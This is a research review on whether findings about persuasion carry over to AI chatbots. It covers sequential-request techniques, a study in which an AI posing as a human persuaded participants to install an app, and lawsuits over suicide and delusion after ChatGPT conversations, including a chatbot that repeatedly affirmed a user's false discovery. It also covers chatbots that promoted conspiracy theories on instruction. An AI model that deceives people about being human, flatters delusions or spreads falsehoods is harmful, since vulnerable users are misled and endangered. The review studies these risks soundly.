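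In the door-in-the-face technique, persuaders start with a request so large that almost everyone refuses, and then ask for what they really want. SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time* describes a successful replication of the original experiment, run 45 years later with 410 people at the University of Cologne. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* gives an average correlation of 0.15 for this technique, almost the same as for foot-in-the-door. Starting small and asking for more therefore seems to have no great advantage over starting large and asking for less.

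The door-in-the-face technique also affects what people say more than what they do. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) reports a correlation of 0.126 between using the technique and people agreeing to a request, and 0.052 between using it and people carrying the request out. The second correlation could be due to chance.

### Asking for blood

Foss and Dempsey (1979), in *Blood Donation and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique*, tested whether the technique works for something people are reluctant to do. In the first of three experiments, they asked students to put a Red Cross poster on their door and then, either immediately or a few days later, to give blood. Of these students, 54% agreed to give blood and 26% turned up, compared with 53% and 26% of students who had received no earlier request. In the other two experiments, some students got a larger first request, to recruit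 four friends as donors, but this didn't clearly help either.

Foss and Dempsey conclude that giving blood is too demanding for a slight change in self-image to matter. That is plausible, but only 43 people turned up to donate across all three experiments. Pooling the results gives an odds ratio of about 1.4 in favour of making a first request, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.6 to 3.3, which is consistent with both no effect and a tripling of the odds.

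The technique has worked better when the second request was also small. Foss and Dempsey cite an experiment in a Toronto suburb where it nearly doubled the number of people who gave to a cancer charity. The average gift was less than a dollar, and 48% of people who had received no earlier request gave.

Past behaviour, by contrast, strongly predicted who turned up. Among students in the first blood experiment who agreed to donate, 82% of those who had given blood before turned up, compared with 21% of those who hadn't. But previous donors had chosen to give blood the first time, so they probably differed from the others all along, and this comparison alone doesn't show that one donation leads to the next.

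### Why a first step might help or backfire

The most common explanation for why the foot-in-the-door technique works is self-perception. Someone who puts up a Red Cross poster may conclude that they are a helpful person, and then act like one when the next request comes. Foss and Dempsey point out that, if so, the technique should fail when people have an obvious outside reason for the first act. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* supports this prediction, since the technique's success depended on whether the first request came with an incentive.

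If self-perception is the main mechanism, the AI petition experiments were poorly suited to producing larger commitments, because participants could attribute their signing to being in a paid study. Someone who raises the subject with a chatbot at home and then signs can't explain it that way.

Another possibility is that people dislike contradicting themselves. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when they act against their own opinions, and may change those opinions to relieve the discomfort. A person who has defended a group to their friends could find it hard to admit having doubts. Many laboratories recently jointly repeated a standard test of the theory and did not find the expected effect. Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *When replication fails*, stress that they tested only one experimental set-up and did not refute the theory.

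A first step can also make people less willing to take the next. In a 1999 research review, the psychologist Jerry Burger argued that several processes operate at once and can work against each other. For example, people may feel pestered if the same person comes back immediately with a bigger request. A chatbot that keeps asking for more within one conversation does the same thing. In the petition study, leading people through increasingly specific promises worked about as well as the average strategy. An assistant that waits a week might do better, although *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* found no relationship between the delay and the technique's success.

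### Feeling that one has done enough

Someone who has signed a petition may feel entitled to ignore the appeal for money that follows. Psychologists call this moral licensing. The first meta-analysis, in 2015, found an average effect of d = 0.31. But Kuper and Bott note in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* that several large replications found a much smaller effect or none.

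Licensing may depend on whether anyone is watching. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and corrected for publication bias. The average effect was 0.51 when participants were observed and −0.01 when they were not. People seem to do good deeds partly to look good, and once they look good, they have less reason to do another.

In 2014 Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza reported that people who had shown token support for a cause ("slacktivism") in private were more willing to give substantial help afterwards than people who had shown it publicly. Conversations with a chatbot are usually private, so a small commitment made in one may be more likely to lead to a large one than a badge on a social media profile, unless people feel that the chatbot is itself an audience.

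Whether the first act requires a sacrifice may also matter. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, cites research in which good deeds that required no sacrifice led to licensing, while those that required one led people to continue. She also cites evidence that recent good deeds tend to lead to licensing and distant ones to consistency, but she considers the whole question poorly understood. If the finding about sacrifice holds up, a signature that requires none is a weak first step, and a persuader would do better to ask for a small sacrifice.

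### Spillover and the Save Darfur campaign

Environmental researchers study spillover, the effect that changing one behaviour has on others that nobody targeted. If a city makes its buses free, for example, people who give up driving might also start recycling, or might feel that they have already done enough. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) found a small positive effect on intentions (d = 0.17) but a tiny negative effect on behaviour (d = −0.03).

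Geiger, Brick and colleagues (2021) updated this analysis in *More green than gray?*, with almost twice as many studies and 26,613 participants. They estimate an effect of 0.15 on intentions and 0.01 on behaviour (interval −0.13 to 0.16). They included only interventions that had increased the first behaviour or reminded people of what they had done before, so interventions that failed to increase the first behaviour can't explain the result.

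An average near zero could hide positive and negative effects that cancel out. Geiger and colleagues found that spillover was more likely to be positive when an intervention gave people a reason to act and did not pay or fine them. Persuasive chatbots typically give reasons. More importantly, a chatbot doesn't have to wait for spillover. The day after someone signs a climate petition, it can suggest joining a campaign group, which that person might never have thought of doing.

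Social media campaigns have collected millions of small commitments. *The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) analysed the complete donation and recruitment records of the Save Darfur Cause, a Facebook group that about 1.2 million people joined. It focused on 1,085,463 members who had joined early enough to have time to donate. According to Science News' *Online causes may attract more clicks than commitments*, 99.76% of these members never donated through the Cause, and almost 95% of the roughly 2,600 donors gave only once.

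Recruiting others was more common than donating, since it was free. UC San Diego's *Raising an Army of Armchair Activists?* reports that 28% of members recruited at least one other person. About four-fifths of members had joined through another member. The small act of joining therefore helped the campaign reach many more people, though hardly any of them gave money.

The records don't show whether joining made people more or less generous, because there was no comparison group. One donor in about 400 members is a very low rate, but the rate among similar people who never joined could have been even lower. Some members may also have given directly to a charity.

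### Who stays for the next step

When some people are keener than others, the share who continue rises with each step, even if nobody has influenced them. Suppose that 100 people come to a meeting. Ten are keen and have a 90% chance of taking each further step, while the other 90 have a 20% chance. About 27% will take the first step, 43% of those will take the second, and 68% of those will take the third. The share rises because most of the less keen people have dropped out, but this looks like growing commitment even though no one has changed.

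Researchers have tracked how many people continued through such a sequence in the Unification Church, a religious movement that asked members to give up most of their former lives. In a 1980 study, the psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 guests at its American workshops, which could last three weeks. About 70% left after the first two days, and roughly one in ten eventually joined. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker reported on more than 1,000 people who attended workshops in the London area. About nine in ten did not join, and most of those who did left within two years.

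These recruiters had far more influence over their guests than a chatbot has over its users, because they could fill whole days with lectures, meals and friendly company. Yet their success rate was low, which is good evidence against the idea that a skilled recruiter can lead almost anyone, step by step, into a total commitment.

Still, one in ten is a high rate, given how few people ever join a sect. Some of that is selection, since the guests had already accepted an invitation to a religious workshop. But neither Galanter nor Barker could randomly send some interested people home and see how many joined anyway, so we can't tell from their counts how much the workshops raised the rate.

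Galanter also found that people who dropped out late had stronger ties to friends and family outside the group than people who joined. Those ties may have stopped some guests who were close to joining. An AI user who has few people to talk to may lack the same protection, even though an AI doesn't cut people off the way a residential workshop does.

To separate selection from influence, researchers have to randomise who gets the first request, as Freedman and Fraser did, and then compare everyone they asked with everyone they didn't. If they drop the people who refused the first request, they are comparing willing people with a group that includes both willing and unwilling people.

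### A week in a simulated romance scam

Some criminals already use a sequence of small steps to take people's savings. In romance-baiting scams, they befriend or court someone online for weeks or months and then introduce a fake cryptocurrency investment. Victims see invented profits and can often withdraw a little real money, which makes a larger payment seem safe. Many lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

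*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. The workers drop targets who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, because maintaining a long friendship takes a lot of labour. The people who lose their savings are therefore a small and unusual share of those who received the first message. AI could change this by reducing the labour needed to keep talking to doubtful targets.

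All 34 insiders the team interviewed from late 2024 onwards mentioned using AI in their daily work, for example to translate messages or draft replies. None described an AI that ran the whole relationship by itself. They said trafficked labour was still cheaper.

To test whether an AI could build the necessary trust, Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long experiment. They told participants they would chat with two people on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day each, as part of a study of online relationships. One partner was a trained member of university staff, and the other was an AI, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that pretended to be human. All conversations were platonic. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

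Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They trusted the AI more than the human partner (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if they trusted both equally). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, while the difference in how reliable each partner seemed could be due to chance. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. Several described it as a good listener, and one called talking to it "almost addictive".

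The AI persuaded 46% of the 22 participants (ten people) to install its app, while the human partners persuaded 18% (four people). Everyone talked to both partners, so the strength of this result depends on how many people installed both apps. By an exact test, the gap is statistically significant only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app from the AI and a puzzle app from the humans, and some people may just have found the productivity app more useful.

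The human partners had only six hours of training and chatted as part of their jobs. Professional criminals have months of practice, and many work under threat of violence, so the experiment doesn't show that AI outperforms them. Gressel and colleagues also say that their 46% does not predict how many people would hand over money. Installing a free app is about as small an act as signing a petition. The experiment does suggest that an AI can keep up a friendship for a week without most people detecting it, and that some will then do it a small favour.

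The study can't show how much the week contributed, because nobody received the request on the first day. Perhaps nearly as many people would have installed the app after one pleasant chat.

### What repeated contact can add

Most studies of AI persuasion involve a single conversation, usually on a day the researchers choose. A persuader who comes back every day has more chances to reach someone when they are receptive. Suppose a person is open to quitting their job on one day in a hundred, perhaps after a row with the boss. A single chat has a 1% chance of falling on such a day, but if those days come at random, there is a 26% chance that at least one of 30 daily chats will. The chance rises even if the chatbot becomes no more persuasive and the person's attitude doesn't gradually shift. An experiment with one chat would find almost no effect, so it wouldn't detect this increase.

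Attachment can also take time to develop, as it did in Kirk and colleagues' month-long study. The romance-scam experiment suggests that attachment may lead people to agree to a small request, but nobody has tested what happens if the requests then grow over months.

Steps can change a person's situation as well as their mind. Someone who has moved in with a religious group may have given up a flat and a job, which makes leaving harder. A scam victim who has already invested £5,000 may pay another £1,000 in invented fees to recover the money. In the threshold model, each of these steps makes it easier to continue or harder to stop. Signing a petition does neither, except that it gives the organisation an email address, so petition studies provide little evidence about sequences of this kind.

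Spreading persuasion over time can also weaken it, because people can change their minds or talk to a friend between conversations. Most of Galanter's guests went home after the first weekend. A fair test would randomly assign people to have either one conversation or a month of them, then ask everyone to do the same moderately demanding thing, such as volunteering for a full day. If the month made little difference, there would be less reason to fear that small commitments add up.

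## What do cases of serious harm after AI conversations show?

No experiment has had people talk to a chatbot for hours a day over several months, but some people do this by choice. A few of them have died by suicide, killed someone or developed serious delusions, and they or their families have sued. These are the most serious harms that people have blamed on AI conversations.

### Three cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Their complaint describes months of conversations that began with homework and became more personal, until the chatbot had become his "confidant and therapist". The parents argue that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations because it already uses similar technology to block requests for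 copyrighted material (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*).

In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use by getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Much of this is compatible with the parents' account, because a chatbot can recommend help many times and still do harm in other messages.

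The second case began with a delusion. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reported that her estate is suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his paranoia and helped direct it at her. Hagens Berman, a law firm involved in the litigation, says that he was mentally ill and had spent hundreds of hours with ChatGPT in the preceding months, and that it expanded on "a delusional world that Mr. Soelberg was more than ready to believe". OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it was improving how ChatGPT recognises distress.

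In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over the next three weeks he became convinced that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that threatened internet security, and he warned government agencies. The New York Times, which analysed the full transcript, reported that he had no history of mental illness, had talked to the chatbot for about 300 hours and had asked it more than 50 times whether the discovery was real. ChatGPT kept reassuring him that it was. His belief began to weaken when he asked Google's Gemini the same question and it told him that the story was almost certainly false.

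### The lawsuits in late 2026

In February 2026, a judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits, including those brought by Brooks and the Raines (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). One of the newest was filed by a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son had also started out using ChatGPT for schoolwork.

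A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, whereas people harmed by a service usually have to prove negligence. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (1 December 2026) says the families are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a related suit over the Connecticut deaths. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows that he was ruling on the overlap with the state cases, not on whether ChatGPT was to blame.

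Other companies face similar claims. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' suits. The settlements don't establish whether the chatbots caused the harm. The company has since gone bankrupt, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states may be able to win on that charge without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

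### What a case can and cannot establish

A case with a complete transcript can establish what the chatbot wrote, in what order, and what the person did next. This is enough to show that such sequences happen. It can also show that a safeguard failed. Brooks's transcript, for example, shows that repeatedly asking a chatbot whether it is telling the truth offers little protection when it keeps saying yes.

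Legal complaints are a weaker source than transcripts because lawyers write them to win and quote the worst messages out of thousands. Much of what the public knows about Soelberg's chats comes from videos he posted himself.

Even a complete transcript can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who is becoming psychotic may spend all night talking to ChatGPT because of the illness, and someone planning suicide may confide in a chatbot because it feels safer than telling a parent. In both cases, long conversations would come before the harm even if they didn't contribute to it. The conversations could also make an existing illness worse, which is roughly what the lawyers in the Connecticut case allege. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a similar suit by a man with bipolar disorder.

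Brooks's case is harder to explain this way because he had no known illness and his belief grew out of the conversation. It is the strongest of the three as evidence that a chatbot can help create a delusion. But people with no history of mental illness can still develop it, and we can't know whether Brooks would have become delusional during those three weeks without ChatGPT.

Lawsuits also leave out the people a chatbot helped, and counting only harm would make any influence look harmful. In a 2024 study, Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 30 of them said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The students may be wrong about the chatbot's effect, as may bereaved parents who blame a chatbot for a death.

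### How common are such conversations?

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious trouble in a given week. The last column gives rough totals based on the about 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
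| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so their numbers can't be added to get a total. OpenAI also warns that its detection system produces false positives, which can outnumber real cases when a condition is rare, as in the breast cancer problem that Enke and colleagues gave their students.

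These figures describe the people who talk to ChatGPT and don't measure its effect on them. In a 2023 US government survey, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. A chatbot with so many users would receive many messages about suicide even if it never made anyone feel worse.

The same is true of deaths. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million ChatGPT users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Raising or lowering the risk by 1% would change the number of deaths by about 720. We can't determine from a few dozen lawsuits whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk.

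### Conversations that people regretted

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for less extreme harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The researchers used AI models to classify the conversations so that no person had to read private chats. They searched for cases where Claude supported false beliefs, or where users let it make moral judgments or personal decisions for them.

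Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or invented information, for example, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But the risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Most transcripts end before the person does anything. In 0.048% of conversations, about 1 in 2,100, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief that Claude supported. Some of these users had ended relationships, moved home or confronted supposed conspirators. In a further 0.018%, about 1 in 5,600, users had apparently acted against their own values on Claude's guidance. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then regretted sending it.

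Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly. Most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it, so they did not yet see a reason for regret. However, false alarms by the classifier could inflate the figures.

The figures also don't measure the share of people whom Claude harmed. One person may have had many of the conversations, and some of the relationships might have ended anyway. Unlike the personal-advice trial, the study had no control group. But it adds evidence that people take serious steps after AI conversations outside the laboratory, and not only in the few cases that reach a court.

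In these conversations, a user often brought a suspicion, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user came back with a larger one. Claude seldom made up a false belief itself. Users were more likely to act when they were strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. They also rated these conversations higher than average, so a company that relied on user satisfaction would not notice the problem.

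### News coverage and suicide

Nobody has measured how chatbots affect suicide rates, but researchers have studied the effect of news coverage for decades. In 2020 the public health researcher Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined 20 studies that mostly compared the number of suicides before and after media reports. Suicides were 13% higher in the weeks after coverage of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports mentioned the method, deaths by that method were 30% higher. General reporting about suicide had no clear association with the number of deaths.

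This is better evidence of cause than the chatbot cases. Readers' distress does not cause a celebrity's death, so it is hard to argue that it produced the coverage. Other events may coincide with the coverage, but their effects are unlikely to run in the same direction again and again.

At the American suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year, a 13% rise lasting a month means one extra death for roughly every 650,000 people. Almost nobody who sees the news acts on it, but in a country of 335 million the rise amounts to about 500 extra deaths.

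Media can also prevent deaths. In a 2010 study of Austrian newspapers, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicide rates tended to fall after articles about people who had considered suicide but found another way to cope. They later studied a song that the American rapper Logic named after a suicide helpline's phone number. Over the 34 days when the song received most attention, the helpline got about 6.9% more calls than expected. There were also about 245 fewer suicides than expected, a fall of 5.5%, though the true reduction could be anywhere from 36 to 453. Guidelines for journalists now recommend leaving out methods and including a helpline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK.

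So brief exposure to a message from a stranger can apparently raise or lower the number of people who die by suicide. This counts against the view that high stakes make people immune to influence. But we can't infer the size of a chatbot's effect from that of a newspaper, because a chatbot can reply to someone in despair and keep talking with them through the night, which could help or harm them.

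### How the cases differ from the experiments

The petition chats lasted about seven minutes, and Brooks talked to ChatGPT for over 2,500 times as long. Even in Kirk and colleagues' month-long study, people spent at most about three hours in total with the chatbot.

The people in experiments also differ from those in the lawsuits. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental health condition, and Luettgau and colleagues filtered harmful replies out of their trial, as they had to. Experiments therefore provide the least evidence about the people and replies central to the lawsuits. Many participants also had someone to talk to after the session, whereas Sharma and colleagues found that about a quarter of the users who relied heavily on Claude had lost or rejected all other support.

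The direction of influence may be the most important difference. Persuasion experiments give the AI a goal and measure how far it moves people towards it. Nobody instructed ChatGPT to convince Brooks of anything. He became convinced because it agreed with him and he hoped it was right. A model could be bad at getting signatures and still be dangerous in this way, because it agrees where a friend or colleague would have expressed doubt. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a flattering chatbot did not push people further towards what they already wanted, but those were single conversations with ordinary participants about fairly ordinary decisions.

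### Separating cause from selection

Medical records could show whether symptoms began before heavy chatbot use or after it. Investigators could also compare the chats of people who died with those of living users of the same age and psychiatric history. Both would be better evidence than lawsuits, but people who are about to get worse may still talk to a chatbot differently from people who are about to recover.

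Randomisation would solve this. It would be wrong to give people a chatbot that researchers expected to harm them, but companies often introduce changes gradually, so a company could release a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first. An independent body could then compare those users' hospital and death records with other users' records, without revealing anyone's chats.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in suicides, researchers would need about 1,700 deaths in each group, which would mean following roughly 12 million Americans per group for a year. ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025, according to the plaintiffs' papers in the California cases, so OpenAI is one of the few organisations that could study groups this large. Suicide attempts are more common than suicides. About 0.6% of American adults report an attempt each year,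 so about 290,000 people per group would be enough if researchers could count attempts reliably.

So far, OpenAI has published a surrogate outcome, the quality of its models' answers. It reports that in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, experts found 52% fewer undesirable answers from its updated GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the lawsuits. The experts agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about which answers were desirable. Better answers probably do help, but these figures don't measure what happened to users.

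## Can findings on persuasion be applied to radicalisation?

Radicalisation is the process by which people come to support political violence or take part in it. Supporting violence and committing it are very different, but *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) argues that governments often treat them as one problem and end up fighting ideas that rarely lead to attacks. If that is right, an AI could make many people's views more extreme and cause very little violence. It could also help someone prepare an attack without changing their views.

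### Opinion and action

McCauley and Moskalenko, who are psychologists, picture opinion and action as two pyramids, with fewer people at each higher level.

| Level | Opinion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feels a personal moral duty to use violence | Breaks the law to attack civilians |
| Third | Thinks violence for the cause is justified | Breaks the law for the cause |
| Second | Sympathises with the cause but doesn't justify violence | Takes legal political action |
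| Base | Doesn't care about the cause | Does nothing |

People can skip levels, and they can be high on one pyramid and low on the other. In polls that McCauley and Moskalenko cite, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified. That would be about 50,000 adults in each country, while perhaps hundreds of people were involved in jihadist violence. McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. The estimate is rough, and some respondents may not have thought much about their answer.

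Some people also act without holding radical views, for example to help a friend who has joined a group, to get revenge or to gain status. The terrorism researcher Marc Sageman has described people who joined a militant group through friends or relatives and adopted its ideology only later.

Opportunity also affects whether people act on radical opinions. Humam al-Balawi, who carried out a suicide bombing at a CIA base in Afghanistan, had posted jihadist messages online for months but did nothing else until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motive why so few people with radical opinions act.

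Attackers who belong to no group are the hardest for this model to explain, because their opinions seem to lead straight to violence. McCauley and Moskalenko reply that many of them resemble school attackers, with a grievance, few friends and often depression, so ideology is not the only cause. But they concede that others are sociable people who turn to violence out of sympathy for victims of injustice, and that these cases do challenge the model. Lone attackers are especially relevant to AI because a person can talk to a chatbot for months without meeting anyone from a movement.

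### How much do opinions matter?

Radical views could be dangerous even if 99% of the people who hold them never act on them. Suppose that 5% of a population justify violence and that they commit half of all attacks. Each of them would then be, on average, 19 times as likely to attack someone as a person outside the group. If an AI raised that 5% to 6%, and the views caused the extra risk, there would be about 9% more attacks. If something else caused both the views and the attacks, such as anger about a relative's death, changing people's opinions would not change the number of attacks.

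*Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) combined 127 studies from democratic countries. Radical attitudes correlated at 0.48 with radical intentions and at 0.30 with radical behaviour. Conner and Norman's average correlation between attitudes and behaviour for more ordinary acts is also 0.30.

A correlation of 0.30 can't describe terrorism in the general population. If 5% of people justify violence and 1 in 10,000 commit it, the correlation can't exceed about 0.04, even if every attacker comes from that 5%. The studies found a higher figure partly because, in some of them, terrorists made up a far larger share of the sample than of the population. Others asked people about their own political violence, which included acts much less serious than terrorism.

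Some characteristics are more closely linked to radical attitudes and others to radical behaviour, as these correlations from Wolfowicz and colleagues show.

| Characteristic | Radical attitudes | Radical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Being male | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Friends who break rules or hold radical views | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Criminal record | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Thrill-seeking | 0.31 | 0.19 |
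| Authoritarian or fundamentalist views | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The strongest correlate of radical behaviour was having been in prison, at 0.63, though only two studies measured it. The results give some support to the idea that opinion and action have different causes. But most of the studies surveyed people only once, so they can't establish cause, and the estimates for behaviour vary widely.

### Why a trial can't settle the question

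Randomly assigning people to talk to an extremist chatbot would be unethical. Researchers would also learn almost nothing about violence from such an experiment, because violence is so rare.

Suppose one person in a million commits a violent political act each year. Researchers who followed 20,000 users of a chatbot for a year would expect 0.02 acts. Even if the chatbot made every user a hundred times as likely to act, they would expect only two, with a 14% chance of seeing none. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the risk, they would need about 24 million people in both the chatbot group and the comparison group.

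If a chatbot with 50 million users doubled their rate of violence from one act per million users a year, there would be 50 more violent acts a year. Crime statistics might show the jump from 50 to 100, but not whether the chatbot or something else, such as a war, had caused it. A rise from 50 to 55 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Recruiting only people who already justify violence would still leave a trial with too few attacks to measure an effect. If they are 5% of the population and commit all of the attacks, their rate is 20 in a million, compared with one in a million overall. Among 20,000 of them, the expected number of attacks would be only 0.4.

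The petition experiments can't fill this gap, because the logistic and Cauchy curves fit their results equally well but give very different predictions for acts this rare.

Researchers therefore mostly study attitudes and intentions. Even *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, which covers 40 countries, measures people's willingness to use violence rather than whether they use it.

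### Extremist media

Before chatbots, researchers studied whether films, news and propaganda radicalise people. Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022), in *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, found only four experimental studies, with 3,196 participants in total. A single exposure raised support for violence, or willingness to use it, by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.19. An effect that size would move an average person ahead of about 53% of the control group instead of 50%.

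Only one of the four studies showed people explicit propaganda, a six-minute video by the terrorist group ISIS. The others used material such as news stories, action films and politicians' violent language. The average is therefore weak evidence about the effect of propaganda, and even weaker evidence about the effect of a chatbot that can answer objections. The result also depends on the statistical method. Estimates that Wolfowicz and colleagues calculated from group averages showed a small increase of 0.19, while those from regression models showed a decrease of 0.10.

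Surveys and comparisons of terrorists with other people show stronger links. Watching television had almost no correlation with radical attitudes (0.01), but seeing radical content online correlated at 0.24 with radical attitudes and 0.23 with radical behaviour. Half of the studies behind the 0.23 figure measured only general social media use, and the two that measured radical content averaged 0.17. Actively seeking out or engaging with radical content correlated at 0.28 with radical behaviour.

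These figures fit the idea that extremist material gradually changes people, but people who already support a movement also look for its videos. Wolfowicz and colleagues rate most of the evidence as low quality, and the studies usually can't show whether exposure or radicalisation came first.

### AI and belief in conspiracy theories

Experiments on conspiracy theories come closer to testing whether AI can spread extremist ideas. In an early study from 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that when people had short conversations with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed, their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

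In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues then tested whether AI could do the reverse. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for or against it. Another AI fact-checked the theories and classified 91% as false.

In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version had similar effects and promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. People rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one. However, belief moved by at least 40 points more often after debunking (16% of people) than after promotion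 (7%).

Costello and colleagues then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. This cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points but hardly weakened debunking. In about 15% of conversations, the model no longer argued for the theory, and often argued against it after starting to present accurate facts. The remaining increase came partly from the model's misleading selection of true statements.

Corrections also worked. After the first experiment, people had a second conversation in which they learned that the AI had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. Their belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. But this correction came immediately, from researchers who knew exactly what the chatbot had said, and a real propagandist wouldn't provide one.

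The fourth experiment tested what people would say in public. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote the theory. The share of people who would post in its favour rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points, and the rise was not statistically significant for any single model. After debunking, this share fell by 24 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among people who talked to it.

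Promotion may still have increased posting slightly. Combining the three models that complied gives a rise of about 8 points, with a confidence interval from roughly 2 to 14. That would be about a third of the effect of debunking, even though promotion and debunking shifted beliefs by similar amounts.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about sharing something that may be false, because it could damage their reputation. This supports the view that a change in opinion can have little effect on behaviour. But someone who plans an attack in secret doesn't face that risk to their reputation, though they have far more serious reasons to hold back.

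Believing that a government is hiding something is also a long way from thinking that violence against it is justified. The participants were unsure about their theories, and the experiments didn't measure support for violence. The results show that many AI models can make people more confident in a false and hostile account of events, which may be a first step up the opinion pyramid.

### The Windsor Castle intruder

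On Christmas morning 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He had a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. Earlier that month he had created an AI companion called Sarai on the app Replika and exchanged long messages with it. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act.

*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) shows that Chail formed his plan before he used the chatbot Replika. He told a psychiatrist that he had thought of the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre of Indians by British troops at Amritsar. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. Hilliard concluded that Chail became psychotic after forming the idea, probably no earlier than September. The chatbot can't have given him the idea, but it may have affected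 whether he went through with it.

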